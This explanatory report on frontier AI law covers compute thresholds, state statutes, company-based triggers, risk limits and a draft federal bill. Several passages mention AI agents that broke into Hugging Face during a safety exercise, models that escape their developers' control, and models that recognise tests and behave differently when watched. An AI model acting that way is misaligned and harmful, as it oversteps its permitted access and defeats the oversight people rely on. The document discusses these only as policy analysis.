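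By then California had tried to use the same threshold to impose much heavier duties. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million worth of computing to train. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), developers' main duties would have been to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take care led to such a harm.

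Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the tech industry group CCIA, summarizes his reasons as concerns that the bill was too broad and not appropriately based on risk. In his veto message, Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

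Both objections also apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later with the same compute threshold. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, whereas SB 1047 would have made them answer in court for failing to prevent a disaster.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, changed in a similar way. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it originally combined the compute threshold with a $100 million threshold for training costs, as SB 1047 did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 aligned it with California's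 law. Illinois then enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

The table compares the three laws. Its sources are the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

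| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in the preceding year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Duties above both lines | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarize risk assessments for each new model; report regularly on risks from internal use | Same | Same |
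| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

The harm in the third row determines what a company's safety framework must cover, but it is not a trigger. The laws count only harm that a model causes by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. They exclude harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

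The laws use capability thresholds at the next step, but the companies write them. Each large developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. New York, for instance, can penalize a company for breaking its framework. This gives companies a reason to set lax thresholds, since meeting a lax threshold counts as compliance and a strict one is easier to violate.

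Illinois's audit only partly solves this problem. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents, which will make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it follows its framework. But the auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements, and those don't specify how dangerous a model may be, so a company with weak thresholds could pass.

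The revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because a company can be well funded without having any revenue. A startup with $5 billion from investors and no product could train a model with ten times the compute in the definition and still owe no safety framework. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish anything about the model before release. The threshold protects small firms that cannot afford a compliance department, but revenue is a poor way to identify them in an industry where investors fund years of research in advance.

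California's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027. It has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler count these among the main advantages of compute. The definitions must also keep up with the frontier, but the department's list of considerations does not include how closely a definition tracks danger.

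### What has weakened the proxy

In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1 did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming without the enormous increase in training that many people had expected. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models in both subjects, and OpenAI almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it.

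The state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning can add far more ability than its share of the compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The model in the earlier example used 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pretraining. If later training makes up a fifth of the total, the count rises to 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, less than half of California's threshold. But if the improvements are equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, the model performs like one trained with 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, well above the threshold.

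That share was about right for 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that later training had grown from about 1% of the computing to 10–20%, and that many observers expected it to keep growing. This weakens one of Heim and Koessler's reasons for leaving later training out of the count.

OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster since early 2026 than in the years before, according to loss figures that Cotra and Denain analyzed in November 2026. Caputo's January 2025 prediction that the era of bigger pretraining runs might be ending therefore looks wrong. At the time, leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and risked running short of good text. But the new figures don't restore confidence in a compute threshold, because loss alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from larger runs and how much from better methods. To the extent that better methods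 explain the gain, a model just below the threshold becomes more capable every year.

Compute that a model uses after training creates a bigger gap, because no training total includes it. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have more time to reason. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the effect in 2024 to making training 100,000 times more efficient. Brown worked on the method, and his extreme figure surely doesn't hold for every task. A company can also run many copies of a small model together without raising its training total, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

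Counting the computing done after training would also cause problems. A popular chatbot can use a vast amount of computing to answer recipe questions from millions of people, which doesn't make it more dangerous than an identical model with fewer users. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what would happen if models learned continuously from use. All of a model's computing might then count as training, and a harmless model could cross the threshold because many people used it.

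Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, lets a company build a capable model that stays below a compute threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, and used them to train several smaller models. One was based on a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, compared with 63.6% for o1-mini. Its training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold and less than a twentieth of California's.

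A stricter definition of training compute would barely help. The preamble to the EU's AI Act already includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but writing 800,000 examples takes very little compute compared with learning from trillions of tokens. To cover a model trained on such examples, a law would have to count the compute used to train the larger model that wrote them. A regulator would then need to know where every developer got its data, and a small company that bought some from a leading laboratory could exceed the threshold.

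Better training methods are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, clearly outperformed the original GPT-4 with about a sixth as much training compute. But chips also deliver more computing per dollar, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computing per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026 and $7 million in 2031.

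The largest training runs have moved far past the compute threshold in the three state laws. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had grown about fourfold a year. From an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4 in 2023, three years of growth at that rate would bring the largest runs to about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, or 13 times the threshold. If growth has stayed anywhere near that rate, the threshold no longer separates the most advanced models from the rest.

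Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than covering a company that poses little danger. The state laws require such a company to file a short report on each new model, and the revenue threshold exempts it from the other requirements. But a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is outside those laws, whatever it can do. If a state agency learned that a small model had alarming abilities in biology, it could not bring the model under the law, whereas the European Commission could do so by designating it. This may be the easiest weakness in the state laws to fix, though California's legislators have already declined to give an official that kind of power.

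### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose a trigger tied to the company rather than to any particular model. Their sample statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced AI in the preceding calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and leave open what covered companies would have to do.

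They compare AI companies to banks. A regulator can approve a drug once, because a pill that has left the factory doesn't become riskier when the manufacturer changes its procedures. A bank's loans and deposits can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole institution. The comparison suits AI developers fairly well, because they update their products constantly and a failure in one part of the company, such as a security lapse, can affect every model it owns.

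A company trigger also covers dangers that do not come from any one model. An employee might steal a training method that would let a rival government build its own powerful systems. A developer might combine a skilled agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it. Neither might justify strict controls alone, so a law that applies to each model separately could miss what they can do together.

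Another advantage of a company-based law is that nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Developers often adjust their models and the surrounding software, and a duty to report on each "new" model leads to arguments about which changes matter. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them. The capability rules that companies and legislators have proposed have this drawback, at least if the developer does the testing. A spending trigger avoids it because a company gains nothing by not knowing what its models can do.

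The obvious way to evade such a law is to split a company into several, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier firms that such a split would be easy to notice. This is convincing, and the state laws already combine affiliates' revenue.

The worse problem is that dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. If a company could spend $50 million to build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion spending threshold would not cover the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They would invest heavily in protecting society against misuse, and they argue that the leading companies would still need supervision because they would be developing the most powerful systems. Both points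 seem right, but they imply that a spending trigger cannot be the only one.

The sample statute also still relies on a comparison with humans, because it counts spending on models whose "express or foreseeable aim" includes reasoning or adaptability at or above the level of "typical human cognition". A company could argue that it aims only to build an excellent programming assistant. The definition is still easier to apply than an AGI trigger, because a regulator would judge what a company is trying to build. The leading developers announce their ambitions openly, though they might disclose less if doing so brought them under the law.

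A regulator can use spending to decide which companies to supervise, but not which models are too dangerous to release. Under a company-based law with duties stronger than disclosure, the regulator would still need capability tests, or some estimate of harm, to decide what a company may do.

California, New York and Illinois have partly adopted this approach. Their laws apply to a company once it trains one model above the compute threshold, but some of the duties concern how it runs its business, including its security and its use of unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a combination a sensible intermediate step. Replacing the revenue threshold with a spending threshold would cover the startup with $5 billion and no customers, but not a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

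### Models that stay inside the company

The EU's AI Act applies less clearly to models that a company has not released, because it regulates what companies place on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act's definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The safety exercise in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face sounds like research of this kind. A company in that position could argue that the Act didn't apply, however much damage the exercise did to others.

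Other parts of the EU's rules, however, suggest that they can apply before a model is released. Providers must notify the Commission when they expect a model to pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would make little sense if the rules applied only after release. The guidelines that PPC Land describes treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run. The Act's preamble also exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might not qualify if it relies on an unreleased model to write the code behind its chatbot, or if its agents get into other people's computers.

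The argument for coverage is strongest when a company trains a model it intends to sell in Europe, since the company will have to meet the duties anyway and the guidelines treat training as part of the model's lifecycle. It is weakest for a model the company never plans to release and uses only for research. Such a model could still be very dangerous, especially if it speeds up the development of its successors.

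The American state laws are less open to this dispute. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. In California, a large developer must summarize its assessments of risk from internal use for the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, even if it doesn't release the model.

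## Can a law act on expected harm to humanity before it happens?

California, New York and Illinois make large developers assess the risk of catastrophe, but none of them sets a limit on that risk. A law could set one and forbid any system that exceeds it. Such a law would address the harm people fear more directly than a compute threshold or a test score does. But someone would have to estimate that risk in advance, and there are no past cases of human extinction to learn from.

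Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, argues in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025) that if a law identifies what it forbids only by the outcome of human extinction, it cannot apply until extinction has happened and nobody is left to enforce it. She was responding to calls to ban AGI that define it as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction.

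Hernandez wants the law to name and ban the features that make extinction possible. Her examples, offered only as illustrations, are the abilities to replicate without human help, to acquire resources on a large scale and to deceive people systematically. She would also impose strict liability, under which a court can punish a developer for violating the ban without finding that it was careless or intended harm. Strict liability makes precise wording more important, because it is harsh to punish a company that could not tell what the law prohibited.

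She also wants precision because companies exploit vague laws. Multinationals arrange their taxes to defeat the law's purpose without breaking its rules, and she guesses that they get away with about 80% of what they attempt. A country can survive that kind of tax avoidance, but a ban on extinction-level AI would be nearly useless if companies could avoid 80% of it.

When a commenter replied that most proposed bans limit chips or computing instead, Hernandez conceded that her description was "probably too broad". The Sanders and Casar bill has a clause of the kind she criticizes, banning systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, but the bill also has a compute threshold and a list of traits.

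### Laws that already act on danger

Hernandez overlooks the word "could". People can judge whether a system *could* cause human extinction before any such harm occurs, just as engineers can judge whether a standing bridge could collapse. The law already acts on risk in this way when police arrest drunk drivers who have not hit anybody.

A US federal appeals court settled a similar dispute about leaded gasoline in 1976. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, argued that the agency first had to prove actual harm. The court disagreed, reasoning that a danger exists before anyone is hurt and that the agency could act on a risk assessment based on incomplete evidence.

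In some of Hernandez's own examples, the law also acts before harm occurs. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data. She says the EU AI Act's prohibited practices are banned only once their harm is measurable, but the Act's ban on manipulative systems also covers those "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm. Her example of European product liability doesn't help her case, though. A manufacturer can be liable despite taking every care, but only after a defective product has caused damage.

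Part of her objection still holds. "Could lead to extinction" sets no minimum probability, and almost any powerful tool could contribute to extinction through some chain of events. A company cannot predict which chains an official will find plausible, so the law needs either a minimum probability or a list of abilities that stands in for one.

### How vague a ban can be

Hernandez was partly responding to TsviBT (2024), who asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* whether it matters that nobody can define AGI precisely, since courts already deal with things that are hard to determine. For example, whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed, which nobody can observe directly. If a company were founded to build a nuclear bomb and blow up a city, authorities would presumably close it well before it obtained any uranium, even if its staff had only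 done mathematics on a whiteboard.

TsviBT therefore suggests laws aimed at intentions, such as a ban on paying anyone whose job description mentions making AGI. Such a ban could slow research even if people could physically evade it, because most researchers want to publish and have society approve of their work. It would be much less useful against a developer who built a dangerous system while trying to make something else. TsviBT also acknowledges that a company could claim to be making a scientific tool that thinks well but doesn't act on its own.

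Hernandez replies that society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about extinction. This is a good reason to worry that the law will miss a dangerous system, but a weaker reason to require a precise definition, because a legislature can also reduce that risk with a broad, vague ban and accept that it will catch many harmless systems. One commenter on her article recommends starting with such a ban and narrowing the definition as knowledge improves. Another would ban every system unless its developers can verify that it cannot become AGI. A third objects that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water.

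Most of the replies to *What could a policy banning AGI look like* on the forum LessWrong were about enforcement rather than wording. One commenter recalled that American export rules arguably made it illegal to export strong encryption, but people exported it anyway. Another described how Chinese dynasties controlled gunpowder through a state monopoly on saltpeter, one of its ingredients. A reply suggested that the AI equivalent of saltpeter would be powerful chips and the machines that make them, which inspectors can find without knowing what AGI is.

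The best defense of vagueness came from a lawyer in Tokyo, who wrote in a comment on Hernandez's article that Japan's tax authority often penalizes companies that obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. The lawyer said the authority publishes answers to companies' questions but does not consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. Companies don't know exactly where the legal line is, so they stay further from it.

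Hernandez worried that AI developers would respond by moving their most dangerous projects abroad. The commenter also acknowledged that the approach depends on honest officials. It probably depends on experience too. A tax authority handles thousands of cases a year, so companies can learn what it tolerates, whereas an AI regulator would oversee only a handful of companies and might be unable to recover from a serious mistake.

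### What arms treaties ban

Hernandez's main model for a precise ban is nuclear arms control. She writes that treaties succeeded by setting thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, instead of banning "whatever weapons might end humanity".

Those figures are real, but they are not treaty bans. The first two are the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantities", the approximate amounts at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The agency uses them to plan inspections and to decide how much missing material is a serious concern. A country can lawfully keep tonnes of plutonium for peaceful purposes, as Japan does, if it declares the material and lets inspectors check it. The missile figures come from an informal arrangement among countries that restrict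 their exports. Hernandez also cites "zero-yield tests", but the treaty that bans nuclear tests forbids any nuclear explosion, and it had not entered into force when she wrote.

The main nuclear ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, is much less precise. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, but the treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. It can omit a definition partly because people broadly agree on what a nuclear bomb is, which is not true of AGI. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, whereas nobody has found an ingredient of dangerous AI as closely tied to the danger. The nuclear example therefore supports using numbers to check compliance, but it doesn't show that a ban has to consist of numbers.

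The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better model because it combines a general ban with lists. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and the type and amount fit that purpose. It also lists chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection.

A 2018 poisoning shows why the convention's general ban and its lists are both useful. Attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The convention did not list Novichoks at the time, but the general ban already covered their use as weapons. Its members added them to the lists the following year. Without the general ban, chemists could have evaded the convention by inventing a new molecule. The lists are still useful because inspectors would otherwise have little guidance on what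 to look for.

An AI law could combine a general ban with a list of dangerous abilities. Regulators would test systems for these abilities and update the list. But the ban could not depend only on the owner's purpose, because a system might escape the control of an owner who meant well. It would have to depend on risk, so legislators would need to decide how much risk is too much and who has to prove it.

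### Making developers show that the risk is low

Max Tegmark wants developers to carry that burden. In the debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark said that a law to stop dangerous superintelligence does not need to define superintelligence. The government would name the harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, losing control of a powerful system or causing the overthrow of the government. Before selling a system that credible experts think could cause harm, a company would have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake in the decision that the risk was small enough. These independent experts would also weigh the system's benefits.

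This approach has two advantages over a list of abilities. A company cannot avoid the law by building something the legislature did not foresee, because it has to show that its product is safe whatever the design. The company can also choose the cheapest way to make the product safe, whether that means removing a dangerous ability or withholding the model from the public.

Tegmark compared the idea to nuclear power, where he said the law requires a company to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building a reactor. American regulators do use that figure as a benchmark, and companies proposing new designs submit risk calculations. But when Tegmark spoke, the legal test for a license was "adequate protection" of the public, and the figure was not itself a condition. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*,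 note that American nuclear regulators use their safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

The benchmark also applies to each reactor separately. The United States has about 94 reactors, so if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there would be about one meltdown a century on average. A limit on extinction risk would have to cover all AI systems together, since one failure would be enough.

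Ball replied that regulators rarely ask a company to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration requires a manufacturer to make positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemical composition of the turbine blades, and about how the company manages risk. It does not require proof that the plane will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could make equally useful statements about a system that can do almost anything.

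He is right about certainty, but a regulator can ask for a low probability of harm instead. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a single plane flying nonstop would go about 114,000 years between such failures. No company can test a plane for that long, so engineers estimate the risk by combining the known failure rates of its parts.

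AI developers have no such record to work from. To show with 95% confidence that an AI agent tries to escape its controls in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, a company would need about 30,000 independent trials with no attempts. It could run that many, but the result would apply only to tasks like those in the trials, and a model that recognized the test might behave differently elsewhere. A company also cannot run trials of extinction. For the worst harms, Tegmark's standard could therefore amount to a ban until somebody finds a better kind of evidence, which he would probably accept but his opponents would not.

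Ball's second, political objection was that once a regulator can reject any system that causes unacceptable harm, people whose income AI threatens will try to broaden the meaning of harm. Ball's example was a rule that a model must not cause job losses. An association of accountants, for instance, could then use a law meant to prevent extinction to block better accounting software.

A legislature could reduce this danger by writing a short list of harms into the law, perhaps only mass deaths and the loss of human control, and denying the regulator the power to add to it. But the law would then not cover a new kind of catastrophe until the legislature changed it. Ball accepts that disasters too large for any company to pay for afterwards are a classic case for public policy beyond lawsuits, so his disagreement with Tegmark is about how much power to give the regulator and how likely those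 disasters are.

### Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways a regulator could use a risk threshold. It could compare each new system's estimated risk with the threshold. It could also use the threshold once, to work out which level of capability is too dangerous, and then test systems for that capability. The second approach avoids making every decision depend on a doubtful risk estimate.

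In the second method, the regulator chooses the limit, maps the ways an AI system could lead to the harm, and then finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a major biological attack. Its analysts think that 50 people a year will try to carry one out, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. The annual chance of an attack is then about 0.05%. A model that triples each person's chance of success would raise this to about 0.15%, which is the most the government allows, so the capability threshold is a tripling of the chance of success.

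If safeguards prevented nine out of ten of these people from getting help, the model would add only 0.005% × (*k* − 1), and the government could tolerate a model that made the rest 21 times as successful. The capability threshold therefore depends on a model's safeguards, and it must be much lower for a copy that anyone can download and modify.

The threshold also depends on guesses, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic each year. If 500 people would try instead of 50, a model without safeguards would exceed the limit once it multiplied their chance of success by 1.2. In the 2025 trial with 153 novices, AI multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by an estimated factor of about 1.4. If that figure carried over to real attacks, the models tested would be well below the threshold for 50 attempts a year but above the threshold for 500.

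Koessler and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend that risk thresholds inform but not determine capability thresholds, and that companies rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They would give risk estimates a larger role if the estimates became more reliable.

There are still good reasons to choose a risk limit. Without one, a regulator might set a strict threshold for hacking and a lax one for biology and not notice the inconsistency. A company that has not committed to a limit in advance can also decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But a limit gives the company a new reason to produce low estimates, which is a strong argument for having somebody else make them.

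Koessler and colleagues also found in 2024 that company frameworks mostly considered whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and ignored how likely that harm was. The definition Hernandez criticized has the same gap. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance if few criminals have access to the model.

### Two forecasts and one limit

Suppose a statute bans any system with more than a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and a regulator consults two experts about a new model. One estimates the chance at 0.1% and the other at 10%, so whether the model is legal depends on which estimate the regulator accepts.

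The statute bans only systems above 1%, so whether it bans this model depends on how the regulator averages the estimates. The ordinary average is about 5%, which is over the limit. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities of very different sizes, is exactly 1%, which is not. If the regulator used the median, a third expert could decide the case. The choice of experts and formula would then affect the outcome more than what the experts knew about the model.

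Real forecasts differ enough to cause this problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing from the UK's House of Commons Library, reports continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

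Better evidence could help. A test result would lower the more worried expert's estimate from 10% to 1% if it were 11 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. That is not an extraordinary demand in many sciences. But if a dangerous system would recognize the test and behave well, it would pass about as often as a safe one, so passing should hardly change anyone's estimate.

The disagreement matters less if the limit is stricter. According to Koessler and colleagues, in the British nuclear industry a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, companies usually have to reduce the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

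Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying is at least as high as the risk of extinction. If the more optimistic expert's 0.1% were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to one in 10,000 a year, which is the threshold at which British regulators consider a risk unacceptable. Both experts would agree that the model's risk far exceeds one in a million.

This suggests that a 1% limit is much too high by the usual standards of safety regulation. A defender of the model could answer that a power station only makes electricity, while advanced AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. Koessler and colleagues agree that benefits should affect how much risk is acceptable. But the risk would also fall on people who receive none of the benefits and on citizens of countries that had no say in the decision.

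### Harm that builds up slowly

Some researchers worry that AI could harm humanity gradually, without a sudden disaster. In this scenario, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over their societies as AI takes over more of the work. Governments currently need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives them a reason to listen to the public. If AI removed that need, citizens might keep the right to vote but lose much of the power that makes governments respect it.

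A rule that applies to each system separately would probably miss risk that accumulates across systems. If every new model added 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a permanent loss of human control, none would come near a 1% limit, but 200 of them together would add about two points. Each developer could also truthfully say that withholding its model would make almost no difference.

A legislature could instead set a limit on the total risk from all models and divide it among developers, as some governments do with pollution permits. But it would need to estimate how much each model adds to the total, which is even harder than estimating the risk from a single dangerous ability.

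Monitoring society directly looks more practical. A government could track how much of its revenue comes from people's wages, how many official decisions a human can still reverse, and whether essential services could run without AI. A sharp decline could trigger a review or a requirement to keep people in certain jobs. Hernandez's objection to waiting for the harm would partly apply, because this trigger is based on outcomes. But a slow loss of influence, unlike extinction, leaves people alive, and they could respond if the trigger applied while they still had the power to enforce it.

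The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is already broad enough to include slow harms, because it covers reasonably foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". Regulators can therefore consider a loss of human influence, but the definition doesn't specify how much loss is too much.

### Very small chances of very large harms

Critics of precaution worry instead that a law based on expected harm would ban too much. Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, advises policymakers to "avoid Pascal's mugging". The name comes from a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises somebody an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for their wallet today. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is big enough, its size multiplied by its tiny probability is still more than the wallet is worth.

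The same arithmetic could distort AI policy. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction. Among the 8 billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths is only 0.008. But if extinction also prevented 10<sup>16</sup> future people from living, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives. A government whose only goal was to minimize expected losses would then choose banning the chatbot over saving 9,000 people from certain death, even though nobody could tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from zero.

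A risk threshold avoids this result because it limits the probability itself. If the limit for extinction is one in a million, a one-in-a-trillion chance is acceptable no matter how many future lives the calculation includes. The objection therefore applies to a law that multiplies probability by harm without setting a minimum probability, but not to the kind Koessler and colleagues propose.

It is also a poor reply to the forecasts in the current debate, because a chance of 3%, or even 0.38%, is thousands of times higher than one in a million. Broughel still writes that governments should evaluate existential risks carefully and prioritize them when the danger "is shown to be of sufficient magnitude". This puts the burden of proof on people who fear the technology, whereas Tegmark would put it on the companies that build it, and that choice decides most cases when the evidence is weak.

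### Who should choose the limit

A British parliamentary committee has asked the government to make that choice. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. The first is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Others include having no requirement for safety evidence before release and no powers to halt a system's deployment.

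The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and that researchers and companies should inform those decisions. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. If the institute thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees, nothing guarantees that the developer will act on the institute's view.

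Koessler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about legitimacy. Scientists can estimate the chance of a disaster, but they have no special authority to decide whether a new medicine is worth a one-in-a-million chance of one. A public choice would also expose a disagreement that politicians can otherwise avoid by promising that AI will be "safe", because a minister would have to defend a law that tolerated a specific probability of a thousand deaths.

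The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty could begin before the government chooses any numbers, but courts and companies would have to decide how much prevention is enough. The committee's report does not bind the government.

### Proving an imminent catastrophe in court

A draft American bill would let the government act on expected harm. Anthropic had been circulating the bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

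The threshold for the size of the harm is fairly low, since 50 deaths is far from extinction, but the word "imminent" could make the test much harder to meet. Suppose a company plans to let anyone download a model, and experts think there is a 5% chance that someone will use it to kill more than 50 people within three years. A judge who read "imminent" as "about to happen" would allow the release, and by the time an attack was close, people all over the world would have copies.

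A judge could also read "imminent" more broadly. In 1996 the Supreme Court said of similar language in a hazardous waste law that the threat has to exist now, but its effects may come later. Under that reading, the release itself could create an imminent risk. The reported wording also leaves open how likely the harm has to be. One judge might accept a 5% chance of disaster, while another might require it to be more likely than not. A bill that stated a probability would avoid this dispute, though the two sides would then argue about the estimate.

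The procedure makes a block harder to obtain. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would then have to make its own detailed case to a federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. A judge with no training in virology might therefore have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

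The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the bill does not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. The department would presumably describe that harm anyway, since it must prove the risk to win. Still, the judge would have to weigh the harm from blocking the model even after the department had proved that a catastrophe was imminent.

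It is reasonable to involve a court, because a government that could ban a model on its own forecast might use that power to punish a company it disliked, and a judge could prevent this. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill with this risk in mind after the executive branch had targeted the company. But a legislature could keep the court's role and make the trigger easier to meet, for example by allowing a short emergency suspension while the court hears the evidence.

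The draft bill would be hard to correct later, because only Congress could strengthen its rules. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and the bill would override state laws on frontier AI. These limits would guard against the expanding regulator that Ball fears, but Hashim argues that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because state courts could no longer suspend one on the ground of catastrophic risk.

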